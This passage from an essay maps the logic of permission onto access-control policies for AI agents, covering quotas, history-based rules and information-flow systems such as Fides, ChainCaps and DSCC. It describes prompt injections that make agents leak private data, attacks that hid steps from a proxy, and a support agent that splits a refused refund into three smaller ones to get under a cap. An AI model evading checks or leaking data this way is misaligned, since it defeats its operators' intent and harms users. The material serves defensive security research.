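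Danny Fox later built similar reasoning into grammar, using a silent operator that means roughly "only" and applies twice. Maria Aloni instead argues that people draw the inference because, when interpreting a sentence, they habitually disregard the possibility that one of the options is empty. Both accounts keep the ordinary logic of "or", in which free choice isn't a law, so the explosion can't start.

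Evidence from negation supports accounts of this kind. Van De Putte notes that "it is not permitted that you take an apple or a pear" usually means that both are forbidden. If permission for "an apple or a pear" meant permission for each, denying it would mean only that at least one is forbidden.

Besides the experiments on time pressure, another objection is that the free choice effect appears in some contexts where the alternative sentences wouldn't have carried the suggestions that the explanation needs. *The case for the strong and conditional analysis of permission* proposes a conditional reading in which free choice is part of the meaning. It argues that this makes it easier to explain why people treat free choice differently from other conversational inferences.

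A policy engine can't infer anything from what the author chose not to say. If the pragmatic accounts are right, whoever turns a manager's sentence into a rule has to draw the inference first and state the result in the rule.

### A permit rule as a set of requests

*Towards A Generic Formal Framework for Access Control Systems* (2012) treats a policy as a function from requests to decisions. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) works with the set of requests that a policy allows. These definitions are enough to determine which principles of permission a permit rule obeys, though this conclusion is an inference from the definitions, not an established result about access control.

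Let [A] be the set of requests that fit description A, such as "send an email", and let *L* be the set of requests that the policy allows. If the policy has a permit rule for A and no forbid rule applies to any request in [A], then all of [A] is in *L*. Suppose P(A) means that [A] ⊆ *L*.

| Principle | In terms of sets | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| P(A or B) gives P(A) and P(B) | If [A] ∪ [B] lies inside *L*, so do [A] and [B] | Yes |
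| P(A) gives P(A or B) | If [A] lies inside *L*, so does [A] ∪ [B] | No, because [B] may lie outside |
| P(A) gives P(A and B) | If [A] lies inside *L*, so does [A] ∩ [B] | Yes |

A permit rule therefore behaves like permission on the open reading and has the same free lunch problem, in which permission to do A also permits doing A and B together. For example, permission to send an email covers sending it with the salary file attached.

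*Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* describes translating a policy into a logical formula that a solver can analyze. A solver could check the strong and weak readings of "the assistant can send email" separately. The strong reading holds if the solver finds no email request outside *L*, and the weak reading holds if it finds at least one email request in *L*.

### Forbid rules, exceptions and closed lists

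Several of the logicians' repairs have close counterparts in a policy language. Guarded free choice and the consistency test correspond to a forbid rule, since both let a permission stand except where a prohibition conflicts with it. The defeasible conditional corresponds to a permit with an exception, such as "unless the attachment is a salary file". The "only" operator and circumscription correspond to a closed argument list, where the permit names the acceptable values and covers nothing else. A safe context is then a list of optional arguments that may vary freely, such as an email's priority flag.

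These designs can give identical answers at first but differ later. Suppose an email can go to staff or to the outside list, and can carry no attachment, a press release or a salary file, which makes six possible requests. The table shows how many requests each design allows at first, and then after each of two separate changes. In one, personnel adds its own permit for emailing salary files to staff. In the other, the company acquires a customer database that the assistant could attach, which raises the number of possible requests to eight.

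| Design | At first | After personnel's new permit | After the customer database arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit all email | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Permit all email, forbid salary files | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Permit all email unless it has a salary file | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Permit email with no attachment or a press release | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Closed list, and forbid salary files | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The exception limits only the permit it belongs to, like personnel's two-year condition on deleting applications. Personnel's new permit can therefore still allow emails with salary files, whereas the forbid rule would block them. If *P*₁ is the set of emails allowed by the original permit for all email, *P*₂ is the set allowed by personnel's permit and *F* is the set of emails with salary files, the agent may send (*P*₁ ∪ *P*₂) \ *F* under the forbid rule and (*P*₁ \ *F*) ∪ *P*₂ under the exception. Personnel may have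 had a good reason for its permit, in which case the forbid rule blocks legitimate work and the exception doesn't.

The closed list still works after the database is added because its author didn't have to foresee it. With the other designs, someone has to notice the new kind of attachment and write another prohibition. The drawback of the closed list is that the assistant can't attach a harmless new document, such as a map to the office, until someone adds it to the list.

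Van De Putte's account has no direct counterpart among these rules, because it concerns whether the agent has an acceptable way to act, not whether a given request is acceptable. It is closer to a test of whether a policy leaves the agent able to do its job. A closed list that leaves out the press release would fail this test if the assistant's task were to send one.

Circumscription is more realistic for a tool than for a restaurant. No one can list every way a diner might misbehave, but a tool's schema lists the arguments it accepts, so an author can go through them one at a time. This works well for recipients and attachments but badly for the text of an email, where the assistant can type out the salaries. All five designs would allow that message and let the assistant send it any number of times.

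## Permissions that run out when used

A Cedar permit for emailing the outside list allows the thousandth email just as it allowed the first. People often intend a more limited permission. For example, "You may eat an apple or a pear" lets someone eat one piece of fruit, not two. Governatori and Rotolo call the difficulty of capturing this limit the resource sensitivity problem and set it aside, noting that solutions have often needed a non-classical logic.

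### How much permission a sentence grants

Barker notes that "you may eat an apple and you may also eat a pear" can grant two pieces of fruit, but "also" doesn't fit into "you may eat an apple or you may eat a pear". So a theory of permission has to cover how much a sentence grants as well as which acts it concerns.

Lokhorst (1997), in *Deontic Linear Logic with Petri Net Semantics*, had already proposed a logic that does this. Lokhorst was responding to Mark Brown's observation that permission to do something twice differs from permission to do it once. Standard deontic logic can't express the difference, because it treats "p and p" as equivalent to p.

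Lokhorst and Barker use linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. A classical proof may use a premise more than once or not at all. Suppose you hold a cinema ticket, and a ticket gets you a seat. Classical logic lets you conclude that you have the seat and still hold the ticket. A proof in linear logic must use each premise exactly once, so you end up with only the seat.

Because premises can run out, linear logic needs more than one kind of "and" and "or". Barker imagines a cook with enough sugar and eggs for a meringue or an angel food cake, but not for both.

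| Formula | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ B | Both, each from its own resources | Meringue and cake, which would take twice the ingredients |
| A & B | Either one, and the recipient chooses | The guest picks the dessert |
| A ⊕ B | One of the two, and the provider chooses | The cook picks the dessert |
| A ⊸ B | Using up A produces B | Ingredients become a meringue |

Lokhorst and Barker write δ for "everything is as it should be" and translate "you may do A" as A ⊸ δ. With *a* for eating an apple and *p* for eating a pear, "you may eat an apple or a pear" becomes (*a* ⊕ *p*) ⊸ δ. The free choice inference is then a theorem, where ⊢ means that the right side follows from the left:

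(*a* ⊕ *p*) ⊸ δ ⊢ (*a* ⊸ δ) & (*p* ⊸ δ)

The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose you eat an apple. From *a*, the logic derives *a* ⊕ *p*.
2. The permission turns *a* ⊕ *p* into δ, so *a* ⊸ δ follows.
3. The same two steps for a pear give *p* ⊸ δ.
4. The one permission is enough to prove either result, so & can join them.

The two results can't be joined with ⊗ to give permission to eat both, because ⊗ requires a separate permission for each half and the speaker gave only one. The sentence doesn't forbid a second piece of fruit either. A host can say "eat as much as you want, so you may certainly have an apple or a pear" without contradiction. Barker counts this against Fox's account, under which the sentence would rule out eating both.

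Linear logic also forbids ignoring premises. If you eat an apple and kill the postman, permission to eat the apple uses up only the first event, and you can't derive δ while the second is left over. The free lunch argument fails for a similar reason. For ⊕, linear logic has no law that "either you pay or you don't", so you can't split ordering a meal into ordering with and without paying.

But this strictness brings back the problem of chewing gum while firing a gun. If you hum while you eat the apple, the humming is left over too. Linear logic has an operator that lets a premise be reused or ignored, so one could use it to treat humming as part of a safe context. Lokhorst acknowledges that some old puzzles remain, including Ross's about mailing or burning a letter.

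Prohibitions are the hardest cases for Barker. "You may not eat this apple or this pear" normally forbids both, but Barker's logic derives only that at least one is forbidden. Barker replies that listeners infer the double prohibition. If only one fruit were forbidden, a helpful speaker who knew which would have named it alone, so both must be forbidden. The speaker can cancel this inference by adding "but I don't know which", though a sensible listener would still avoid both. The reply is plausible, but it makes Barker's account look less different from its pragmatic rivals, which derive the double prohibition from logic and free choice from conversation, while Barker does the reverse.

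### A wider grant that blocks a wanted sequence

Access policies usually handle "how much" with a quota, a limit on how many times an agent may use a permission. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language for AI agents in which every permission has a quota, set to one by default. A single permission covering both an apple and a pear, with a quota of one, would grant what Barker's speaker offered. Agenra counts each use against the quota before it runs the tool, and the use still counts if the tool fails. This is cautious, because an email tool that returns an error may still have sent the email.

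Suppose a task requires an agent to delete A and B once each, and the policy lists two permissions:

1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

For each call, Agenra goes down the list and deducts one use from the first matching permission that has any left, which is called first-fit allocation. Someone then widens permission 1 to "delete A or B, once".

| Calls | Before the change | After the change |
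|---|---|---|
| A, then B | Both allowed (A uses permission 2, B uses permission 1) | A uses permission 1, so B is refused |
| B, then A | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| A, then A | Second call refused | Both allowed (permission 1, then permission 2) |
| B, then B | Second call refused | Second call refused |

The change removed nothing from the policy, but the agent can no longer delete A and then B. It can now delete A twice, which nobody wanted. With payments instead of deletions, the same problem would let the agent pay supplier A twice. A reviewer who tested each deletion separately, or who tried B before A, would find nothing wrong. In Cedar, adding a permit can't block a request, because permits aren't used up when they allow one.

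Quotas from different authors can also add up. Agenra counts the uses of each permission separately, so if the manager and the communications department each allow one email to the outside list, and both permissions are in the same list, the assistant may send two. Agenra partly remedies this by checking every call against two lists, one for the user and one for the application. If the user's list allows two sends and the application's list allows one, the second send fails.

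### Choosing which permission to charge

A better choice of permission would make the lost sequence possible again. If the engine used the narrowest matching permission, deleting A would use permission 2 and leave permission 1 for B. If the agent submitted both deletions as a batch, the engine could search for any assignment of permissions that covers both. Neither method would stop the agent from deleting A twice, because the widened policy contains two permissions that cover A, so preventing that requires a separate limit on deleting A.

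When calls arrive one at a time, no method of choosing which permission to use up can allow every sequence that the permissions could cover. Shivakumar and colleagues give the example of two single-use permissions, one to delete "A or B" and the other to delete "A or C". The agent deletes A first. If the engine uses up "A or B", a later deletion of B will fail, and if it uses up "A or C", a later deletion of C will fail. The two permissions could cover either pair of deletions, but the engine has to choose which one to use up before the next call arrives.

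This is a special case of a result about music players. In *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, Barth and Mitchell (2006) proved that any algorithm that decides which right to use as each action occurs will sometimes refuse actions under a more flexible license that it allows under a stricter one. In one of their examples, which Shivakumar and colleagues reran, a license allows one play of song a, b or c, plus one play of song d under a dated right. The player uses dated rights first. If the publisher extends the dated right to "a or d", a customer who plays a uses up that right and can't then play d. The number of allowed sequences of up to two plays rises from 11 to 15, but only 10 of the original 11 are still allowed.

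Barth and Mitchell propose two remedies. A publisher can keep to a class of licenses for which the problem doesn't arise, or the player can revise its earlier decisions about which right it used. Their algorithm for the second remedy is based on linear logic and uses negation to undo an earlier decision. An agent's policy engine could do the same, counting the deletion of A against the other permission once the agent asks to delete B. The engine would still let the agent delete A twice.

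### Safety and preservation

Shivakumar and colleagues keep first-fit allocation and instead check each revision of the policy for two properties. A policy is safe if it allows none of the effects that a separate specification forbids. A revision preserves existing workflows if every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed is still allowed when the tools return the same results. If Seq(*P*) is the set of sequences that policy *P* allows, a revision from *P* to *P*′ preserves workflows when

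Seq(*P*) ⊆ Seq(*P*′).

Progent's test for automatic updates requires the opposite inclusion, but for single calls instead of whole sequences.

For the deletion task, Shivakumar and colleagues listed six workflows that had to keep working: deleting A alone, deleting B alone, and deleting both in either order, as a batch or in separate calls. The specification forbade deleting A twice, deleting B twice or deleting a third object, C.

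| Revision | Workflows that still work | Forbidden sequence possible |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two original permissions | 6 of 6 | No |
| Add a second permission to delete A | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| Remove the permission to delete A | 1 of 6 | No |
| Widen "B" to "A or B" | 4 of 6 | Yes |

All four combinations occur, so neither property implies the other. A team that tests only whether its agent still works will miss the second permission to delete A, because all six workflows still succeed.

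### Comparing the old and new ledgers

Running a few workflows can't establish preservation for untested sequences of calls, so Shivakumar and colleagues compare the old policy's ledger with the new one's. A ledger records how much of each quota the agent has used. Whenever the old ledger leaves enough quota for a call, the new one must too, and the two ledgers that result from the call must pass the same test. If every pair reachable in this way passes, any sequence of calls that succeeds under the old policy also succeeds under the new one, whatever its length. Logicians call such a relation between two systems a simulation.

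The widened deletion policy fails at the second step. After the agent deletes A, it can still delete B under the old ledger, but the new ledger has only a deletion of A left.

Raising a quota always passes. At the start, each permission has at least as many uses left in the new ledger as in the old. If a call uses the same permission in both ledgers, that permission loses one use in each. The call may instead use an earlier permission on the list in the new ledger, but only if that permission is already exhausted in the old one, so every permission still has at least as many uses left in the new ledger.

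Adding permissions to the end of the list is also safe for existing workflows, as is swapping two neighboring permissions that never match the same call. The software can certify these kinds of change from their form. For other changes, a Python program proposes a set of ledger pairs and Lean checks that the set has the required property.

Shivakumar and colleagues tried the checks on 51 revisions they wrote themselves, including all 24 orderings of a four-permission policy. The checks certified all 21 revisions that preserved every workflow, 16 by form and 5 by a proposed simulation. They certified none of the 30 that lost a workflow, and a replay confirmed each loss. Perfect separation is encouraging, but the revisions aren't a sample of the changes real teams make. The method can also fail to certify a harmless revision, so a missing certificate doesn't prove that anything broke.

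The guarantee assumes that the agent starts a fresh task and makes calls one at a time, not in parallel, and that outside services return the same results under both policies. It also relies on unverified Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the checker.

Another revision came from Dyad, an open-source program for building apps, whose developers raised a free-message quota from five to ten. The check certified the increase. But Dyad refunds the quota when a message fails and resets it after a period, and Agenra does neither, so the certificate covers only successful messages sent one after another within a single period.

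### Rules that depend on earlier calls

Amazon's policy language Dogwood can limit repeated use by checking the session's history. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that AgentCore records events under a session identifier, and that a rule can refer to events from the past 24 hours. A call can leave a request event, a response event if the tool succeeds, and an error event if the tool fails or a rule denies the call. According to InfoQ (2026), Dogwood computes the condition from the history and passes the result to Cedar in the request's context, and Cedar then decides by its usual permit and forbid rule. Ready-made operators test whether an event happened, count events or distinct values, and add up amounts.

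AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes two rules that make a pair of actions mutually exclusive. Each rule forbids one action if the agent has requested the other in the past two minutes. Rules like these would let someone eat an apple or a pear but not both. They would still allow a second apple, so the policy would also need a rule that counts how many apples have been eaten.

Such rules complicate Cedar's guarantee that adding a permit never narrows access. The guarantee still holds for a given history, but a new permit can change the history. In AWS's example, an agent that reads an account's transactions can't transfer funds for the next two minutes. If no rule permits the reading, the attempt leaves only an error event, and the agent can still make a transfer. Once someone adds a permit for the reading, the same attempt succeeds and blocks transfers.

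In another AWS example, each approval covers one transfer. The rule permits a transfer if none has completed since the latest approval. It has to count only completed transfers, because the current request is already in the history and would otherwise use up its own approval. If an agent sends two transfers at once, both could apparently pass on one approval, because neither has completed when the engine checks the other. Agenra avoids this by deducting from the quota before the tool runs and finishing each call before starting the next.

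### Refunds below the cap

Suppose a shop's support agent may issue any refund of up to $500 without asking a person. The rule's author meant that no customer should get back more than $500 without review. A customer asks for $1,200. The policy engine refuses that refund, so the agent, trying to be helpful, issues three refunds of $400 instead. The engine allows all three because the rule checks each refund separately against the cap. With a cap of *c*, *n* refunds can total *nc*, and the rule doesn't limit *n*.

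A forbid rule in Dogwood can express the author's intent. The rule adds up the refund requests from the past 24 hours, including the current one, and applies if the sum exceeds $500.

| Refund | Total if all are allowed | Cap on each refund | Cap on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $400 | $400 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Second $400 | $800 | Allowed | Denied |
| Third $400 | $1,200 | Allowed | Denied |

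Whether a transfer that exactly uses up a budget is allowed depends on whether the policy forbids reaching the limit or only exceeding it. AWS's example forbids any transfer that would bring the total to 3,000 or more, so it denies the third of three transfers of 1,000. A policy author who thinks of 3,000 as the budget might expect that transfer to be allowed.

As written, the refund rule adds together the refunds for every customer the agent serves in a session. A second customer who is owed $300 would bring the total to $700 and get nothing. The author can fix this by counting only earlier refunds whose customer number matches the current request. If the agent can also issue store credit through another tool, the author has to count those credits too, because the sum covers only the actions the rule names.

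The total also covers only one session. The caller supplies the session identifier, so three $400 refunds in three sessions pass even with the cap on the sum. AWS warns that such limits are not a security control against a determined caller. A customer who opens a new chat for each refund might exceed the limit without knowing it exists. A running total kept for each customer in the shop's payment system would not depend on the session.

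Even tightening the rule can let the agent refund more money. When someone adds or updates a history-based rule, AWS ends the open sessions, and each new session starts with an empty history. Suppose the agent has refunded $400 to a customer when the finance department lowers the limit from $500 to $300. The total resets to zero, so the agent can refund another $300, bringing the customer's refunds to $700, more than either limit was meant to allow.

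## Permitted tool calls that break a policy when run in sequence

Enforcing a cap on total refunds requires only a running sum. The salary report needs a different kind of rule, since the company objects to the assistant's email only because of a file the assistant opened three calls earlier. A source is a place an agent reads data from, such as the salary spreadsheet. A sink is a place where data goes or an effect occurs, such as the outside mailing list. Permission laundering is the use of individually permitted calls to move data from a source to a sink where that data isn't allowed.

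### What a check on each call can't express

Suppose a policy allows or denies each request without regard to earlier ones, and let *L* be the set of requests it allows. The agent can then make any sequence of calls drawn from *L*. Consider the rule "don't email outsiders after reading a salary file". The rule permits reading the file, so the read must be in *L*. It also permits an outside email if the agent hasn't read a salary file, so the email must be in *L* too. The policy therefore allows the read followed by the email, which the rule forbids. No choice of *L* matches the rule exactly, and a company using such a policy can prevent the forbidden sequence only by banning all reading of salary files or all outside email.

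*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) describes a policy as a function of the agent, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes and any shared state. Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the earlier steps, so it can't express a rule that depends on them.

One remedy is to let rules refer to the history of calls, as Dogwood's do. *Sapien* (2026) presents a language in which a policy describes whole sequences of calls, much as a regular expression describes strings of text. The engine adds the proposed call to the history and allows it only if the result could begin an allowed sequence. It therefore denies by default any sequence the policy doesn't describe. A policy can also carry values from one step to the next, so it could require a payment to go to the account number in a bill the agent has just read. Some conditions can be written in plain language for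 a language model to judge, and these are only as reliable as the model.

### The copied configuration file

A rule about the order of calls isn't always enough. Adam and colleagues tested two versions of a project in which the agent copies a configuration file and then publishes the project. In one version the file contained a private key, which leaked on GitHub, and in the other it only turned on detailed error reports, which was harmless. A rule that looks only at the order of calls must allow both or block both.

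Adam and colleagues replayed recordings of the two sessions with different protections in place. A sandbox that applied one fixed set of rules to all the tools allowed both projects to be published, including the one with the key. Their prototype published the harmless project and prevented the leak. It sets a separate policy for every call, so for the second call it can either cut off the network or hide the configuration file and publish the rest of the project.

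However, the prototype relied on what the researchers call an oracle to supply a suitable policy at each step, and they had made the agent aware of whether the file was sensitive. The result shows that software can enforce the distinction once someone has drawn it. In practice, something has to record that the file contains a secret and keep that record attached to any copies the agent makes.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

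In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warns against giving an agent three capabilities at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

If an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and send data out, a prompt injection can make it fetch the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of these capabilities stops the theft, because the attacker then has nothing to steal, no way to instruct the agent or no way to receive the data.

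The three capabilities often come from different tools, and Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different sources. A single tool can also supply more than one. For example, a tool that reads private email also exposes the agent to strangers' instructions, because anyone can send email to the account. GitHub's MCP server supplied all three, since it could read public issue reports, read private projects and propose changes that outsiders could see. Ways for data to leave are easy to overlook, because even loading an image can pass data to whoever runs the website hosting it.

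Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely. Some vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security. His advice is sound, but the office assistant needs all three capabilities. If the company removed its access to salary files, web search or outside email, the assistant couldn't do what the manager asked.

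Avoiding the trifecta doesn't prevent accidents either. If the industry pay figures came from a trusted report in the company's own files, the assistant would have only two of the three capabilities. It could still email the salaries to the subscribers by mistake, since that doesn't require an attacker.

### How many vulnerabilities need several tools

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools in total. It confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications.

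Of the 365 vulnerabilities in the original results, 302 (82.7%) required several tools and 63 required only one. Among later papers, *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) also gives the multi-tool number as 302, whereas Jiang and colleagues describe all 365 as multi-tool vulnerabilities.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find a fix for a software bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they run a stranger's code on the user's machine. In all the flaws in the study, text from a user or an outside source similarly reaches a dangerous operation, such as a system command or a database query. The study therefore doesn't measure how often confidential data leaks during ordinary work. It does show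 that testing tools one at a time would have missed most of the flaws in these applications.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and updates them as programs copy and combine it. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), the labels most often record confidentiality (who may see the data) and integrity (whether someone untrustworthy may have influenced it).

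*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents in Fides, a system built at Microsoft. A confidentiality label in Fides can be the set of people who may read a piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, the result gets the intersection of their labels. If only personnel and the directors may read the salary file, and anyone may read the industry figures, then only personnel and the directors may read a summary of both. Integrity labels combine by union instead. Anyone who may have influenced a part of the summary may have influenced the whole, so one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted.

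Fides can check two rules before each tool call:

1. The agent may take a consequential action only if everything that influenced the action is trusted.
2. The agent may send data through a channel only if everyone who receives it there is among the data's permitted readers. If *S* is the set of permitted readers and *R* the set of recipients, the rule requires *R* ⊆ *S*.

The second rule stops the salary email, whether or not an attacker is involved, because the outside subscribers aren't permitted readers of the summary.

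The first rule stops planted instructions, but it would also stop much ordinary work. Once the model reads one email from a stranger, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the agent can't take any consequential action. Fides avoids this by storing the untrusted text in memory, outside the conversation, and showing the model only a name for it. Without reading the text, the model can still use that name to tell a tool to forward it.

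When the model needs to know what the text contains, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, a second, isolated model with no tools reads the email and answers in a fixed format such as yes or no. An attacker who wrote the email can change that answer but can't pass a new instruction to the first model. CaMeL also keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. Both systems follow a design that Willison published in 2023.

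Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent with no rules. With the rules enforced, none succeeded, even against an agent that didn't hide text. Hiding the text mainly affected how much work the agent could still do.

| Tasks completed without attacks | Office work | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
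| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

On average, Fides completed 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules, and 16 points more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Some of the remaining losses are unavoidable under these rules because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule is meant to prevent.

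The perfect security score is partly due to how the data was labeled. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labeling its own data doesn't know which types future attacks will use.

Fides also doesn't track what people can infer from the agent's choices. Suppose a manager tells the assistant to place the usual cake order with an outside bakery if average pay rose this year, and the ordering tool takes no arguments. The order contains nothing from the salary file, but a baker who knows about the instruction learns that pay rose. Costa and colleagues guarantee only what they call explicit secrecy, which covers the data that tools pass along but not the decision to call a tool. They argue that preventing these inferences would amount to banning every call with a publicly visible effect once the agent had read anything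 confidential.

### A budget for each piece of data

A set of readers is a natural label for email, but other sinks, such as folders and programs, don't have readers in the same sense. ChainCaps, a system by Jiang and colleagues, instead records where each piece of data may still go. It runs as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so neither needs changes.

ChainCaps describes each use of a sink as an operation and a scope, such as "send email to addresses at the company" or "write files in the personnel folder". A piece of data's budget is the set of uses still allowed for it. A budget that includes a wide scope also includes every narrower scope within it, so data that may go to anyone at the company may go to Alice, who works there.

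The budgets come from manifests. A manifest declares what a tool reads, what effects it has and where its output may go. ChainCaps then applies three rules:

1. **Sources.** A value *v* that enters from source *o* gets that source's initial budget: *B*(*v*) = Init(*o*).
2. **Transfers.** When tool *t* turns the inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the output's budget is *B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ). The manifest sets Pass(*t*), the widest budget that anything produced by the tool may have.
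3. **Sinks.** Let Req(*t*, *a*) be the sink use that a call to tool *t* with arguments *a* requires. The proxy allows the call only if Req(*t*, *a*) is in the budget of every value that contributed to *a*.

For the salary report, suppose the assistant looks up the industry figures first and then opens the spreadsheet.

| Item | Budget |
|---|---|
| Industry pay figures | Show to the manager, save in any folder, email to anyone |
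| Salary spreadsheet | Show to the manager, save in the personnel folder |
| Pass-through set of summarize | Every sink |
| Finished report | Show to the manager, save in the personnel folder |

The report's budget is the intersection of the three sets above it. Emailing the outside list isn't in that intersection, so the proxy blocks it, but the manager can still read the report on screen. The personnel department's condition, "for internal reports", becomes the spreadsheet's initial budget and still applies after the assistant summarizes the contents.

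Jiang and colleagues prove a non-amplification theorem. If ChainCaps allows a sink call without a special exemption, then the required use was in the initial budget of every source that contributed to the call:

Req(*t*, *a*) ∈ Init(*o*) for every contributing source *o*.

The proof starts at the sources, where each value has exactly its source's budget. Each tool computes its output's budget by intersection, which can remove uses but never add one. So after any number of tool calls, a value's budget contains only uses that were in the initial budget of every source it came from. The sink rule permits a use only if it is in the budgets of all the contributing values, so the use must also be in all those initial budgets. This is narrowing composition, in which adding a tool, rule or party can remove authority but never add it.

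The proxy has no access to the model's internals, so when the assistant writes an email, the proxy can't determine which earlier text the model drew on. ChainCaps therefore keeps a budget for the whole conversation, which is the intersection of the budgets of everything the model has read, and applies it to whatever the model writes next.

This is safe, but it can also block harmless calls. In the original order of calls, the assistant opened the spreadsheet before it searched the web. Its search query would then inherit the spreadsheet's budget, and if the manifest counts a web search as sending data outside, the proxy would block a harmless search for industry pay. It would also block an unrelated email later in the same conversation. In a set of difficult but legitimate scenarios, resetting the conversation's budget between tasks reduced the share that ChainCaps wrongly blocked from 45%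 to 20%.

### How well the budgets worked

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 56 attacks and 26 legitimate tasks. They ran each of the 82 tasks three times with each of five models. An attack counted as successful if restricted data reached, or helped to authorize, a sink outside its budget.

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Legitimate tasks completed with ChainCaps |
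|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Jiang and colleagues chose tasks that focus on policy violations caused by combining permitted calls, so the 25–68% attack success rate without protection doesn't estimate how often ordinary office work goes wrong. Most of the attacks that succeeded despite the proxy hid a step from it, for example by having the agent write a script and run it later.

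Manifest quality mattered far more than the choice of model. In a separate test, expert manifests blocked every attack and let all the legitimate tasks finish. Manifests written with a checklist blocked 90.9% of attacks. Naive manifests blocked only 27.3% and also stopped half of the legitimate work. The test could have included as few as 11 attacks, since the percentages match 10 of 11 and 3 of 11, so the exact values may not be reliable, but the drop is still large enough to take seriously.

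Jiang and colleagues also argue that budgets suit this job better than plain secrecy labels. Ten independent sinks give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of permitted sinks. A system that gives each value one plain label needs a different label for each set, whereas a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries. In their replay of recorded GPT-5.1 attacks, ChainCaps blocked 59.5% and a simplified version of Fides that used plain labels blocked 16.1%. Fides itself can use sets of readers and combine them by intersection, much as ChainCaps combines budgets, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the full system would perform.

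### Combining the tools' policies before work begins

ChainCaps intervenes when data is about to reach a forbidden sink. The Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC), from Schneider and colleagues at Microsoft, is designed to stop many dangerous combinations before the agent makes its first call. DSCC requires a security policy for every tool. When an agent requests a set of tools, DSCC merges their policies into a single policy for the session.

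| Part of the policy | How DSCC combines it |
|---|---|
| Security controls, each set to allow, restrict or deny | Takes the most restrictive setting for each control |
| Data classification, from Public through Internal and Confidential to Restricted | Takes the highest |
| Ban on sending data outside | Applies it to the session if any tool has it |
| Network zones where the tool may run | Keeps only zones that every tool permits |
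| Maximum length of the session | Takes the shortest |

DSCC refuses a session if its merged policy contradicts itself. For example, it never allows a tool that handles Confidential data in the same session as a tool that sends data outside. Adding a tool can only tighten the merged policy, so DSCC also uses narrowing composition.

A reviewer cannot safely approve a set of tools just because every pair in it passes a check. Suppose tool 1 may run in network zones A and B, tool 2 in B and C, and tool 3 in A and C. Each pair shares a zone, but no zone permits all three tools.

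| Tools in the session | Zones they share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | B | Passes |
| 2 and 3 | C | Passes |
| 1 and 3 | A | Passes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | None | Fails |

Schneider and colleagues state that zones are the only part of their scheme where a group of tools can fail even though every pair passes, but their final check seems to allow another case. It rejects a session that combines an outbound tool, data classified above Public and a boundary control set to deny. If tools can have different classifications, each of three tools could supply a different one of these conditions, so every pair would pass but the three together would fail.

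DSCC has two modes. In clearance mode, the default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the session. Taint mode drops this requirement but still keeps sensitive data away from outbound tools. Schneider and colleagues wrote 16 policies covering 32 tools, including those of a typical coding agent, and tried every combination of two or three policies.

| Combinations | Blocked in clearance mode | Blocked in taint mode |
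|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 95 (79.2%) | 51 (42.5%) |
| 560 triples | 535 (95.5%) | 339 (60.5%) |

In clearance mode, this leaves 25 usable pairs and 25 usable triples, each containing only policies with the same classification. Taint mode leaves 69 pairs and 221 triples, but none of them joins an internal tool to an outbound one. Neither mode allows the email policy in any combination. The percentages depend on how these 16 policies are spread over the four levels, so another company's tools would give different ones.

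DSCC would severely restrict the office assistant. The catalog classifies reading files as Confidential and web search as Public and outbound, so DSCC would refuse a session with both. This would block the salary report, but also a comparison of two public documents with something on the web. Schneider and colleagues didn't test how many real tasks an agent could finish under these rules.

They accept that some tasks will be blocked because a blocked task, unlike a leak, is recoverable. Someone can see which tool's policy caused the refusal and refine that policy. They also suggest splitting long jobs into smaller sessions. One session could then write the salary summary and another could send it, so splitting is safe only if the summary keeps its classification between sessions.

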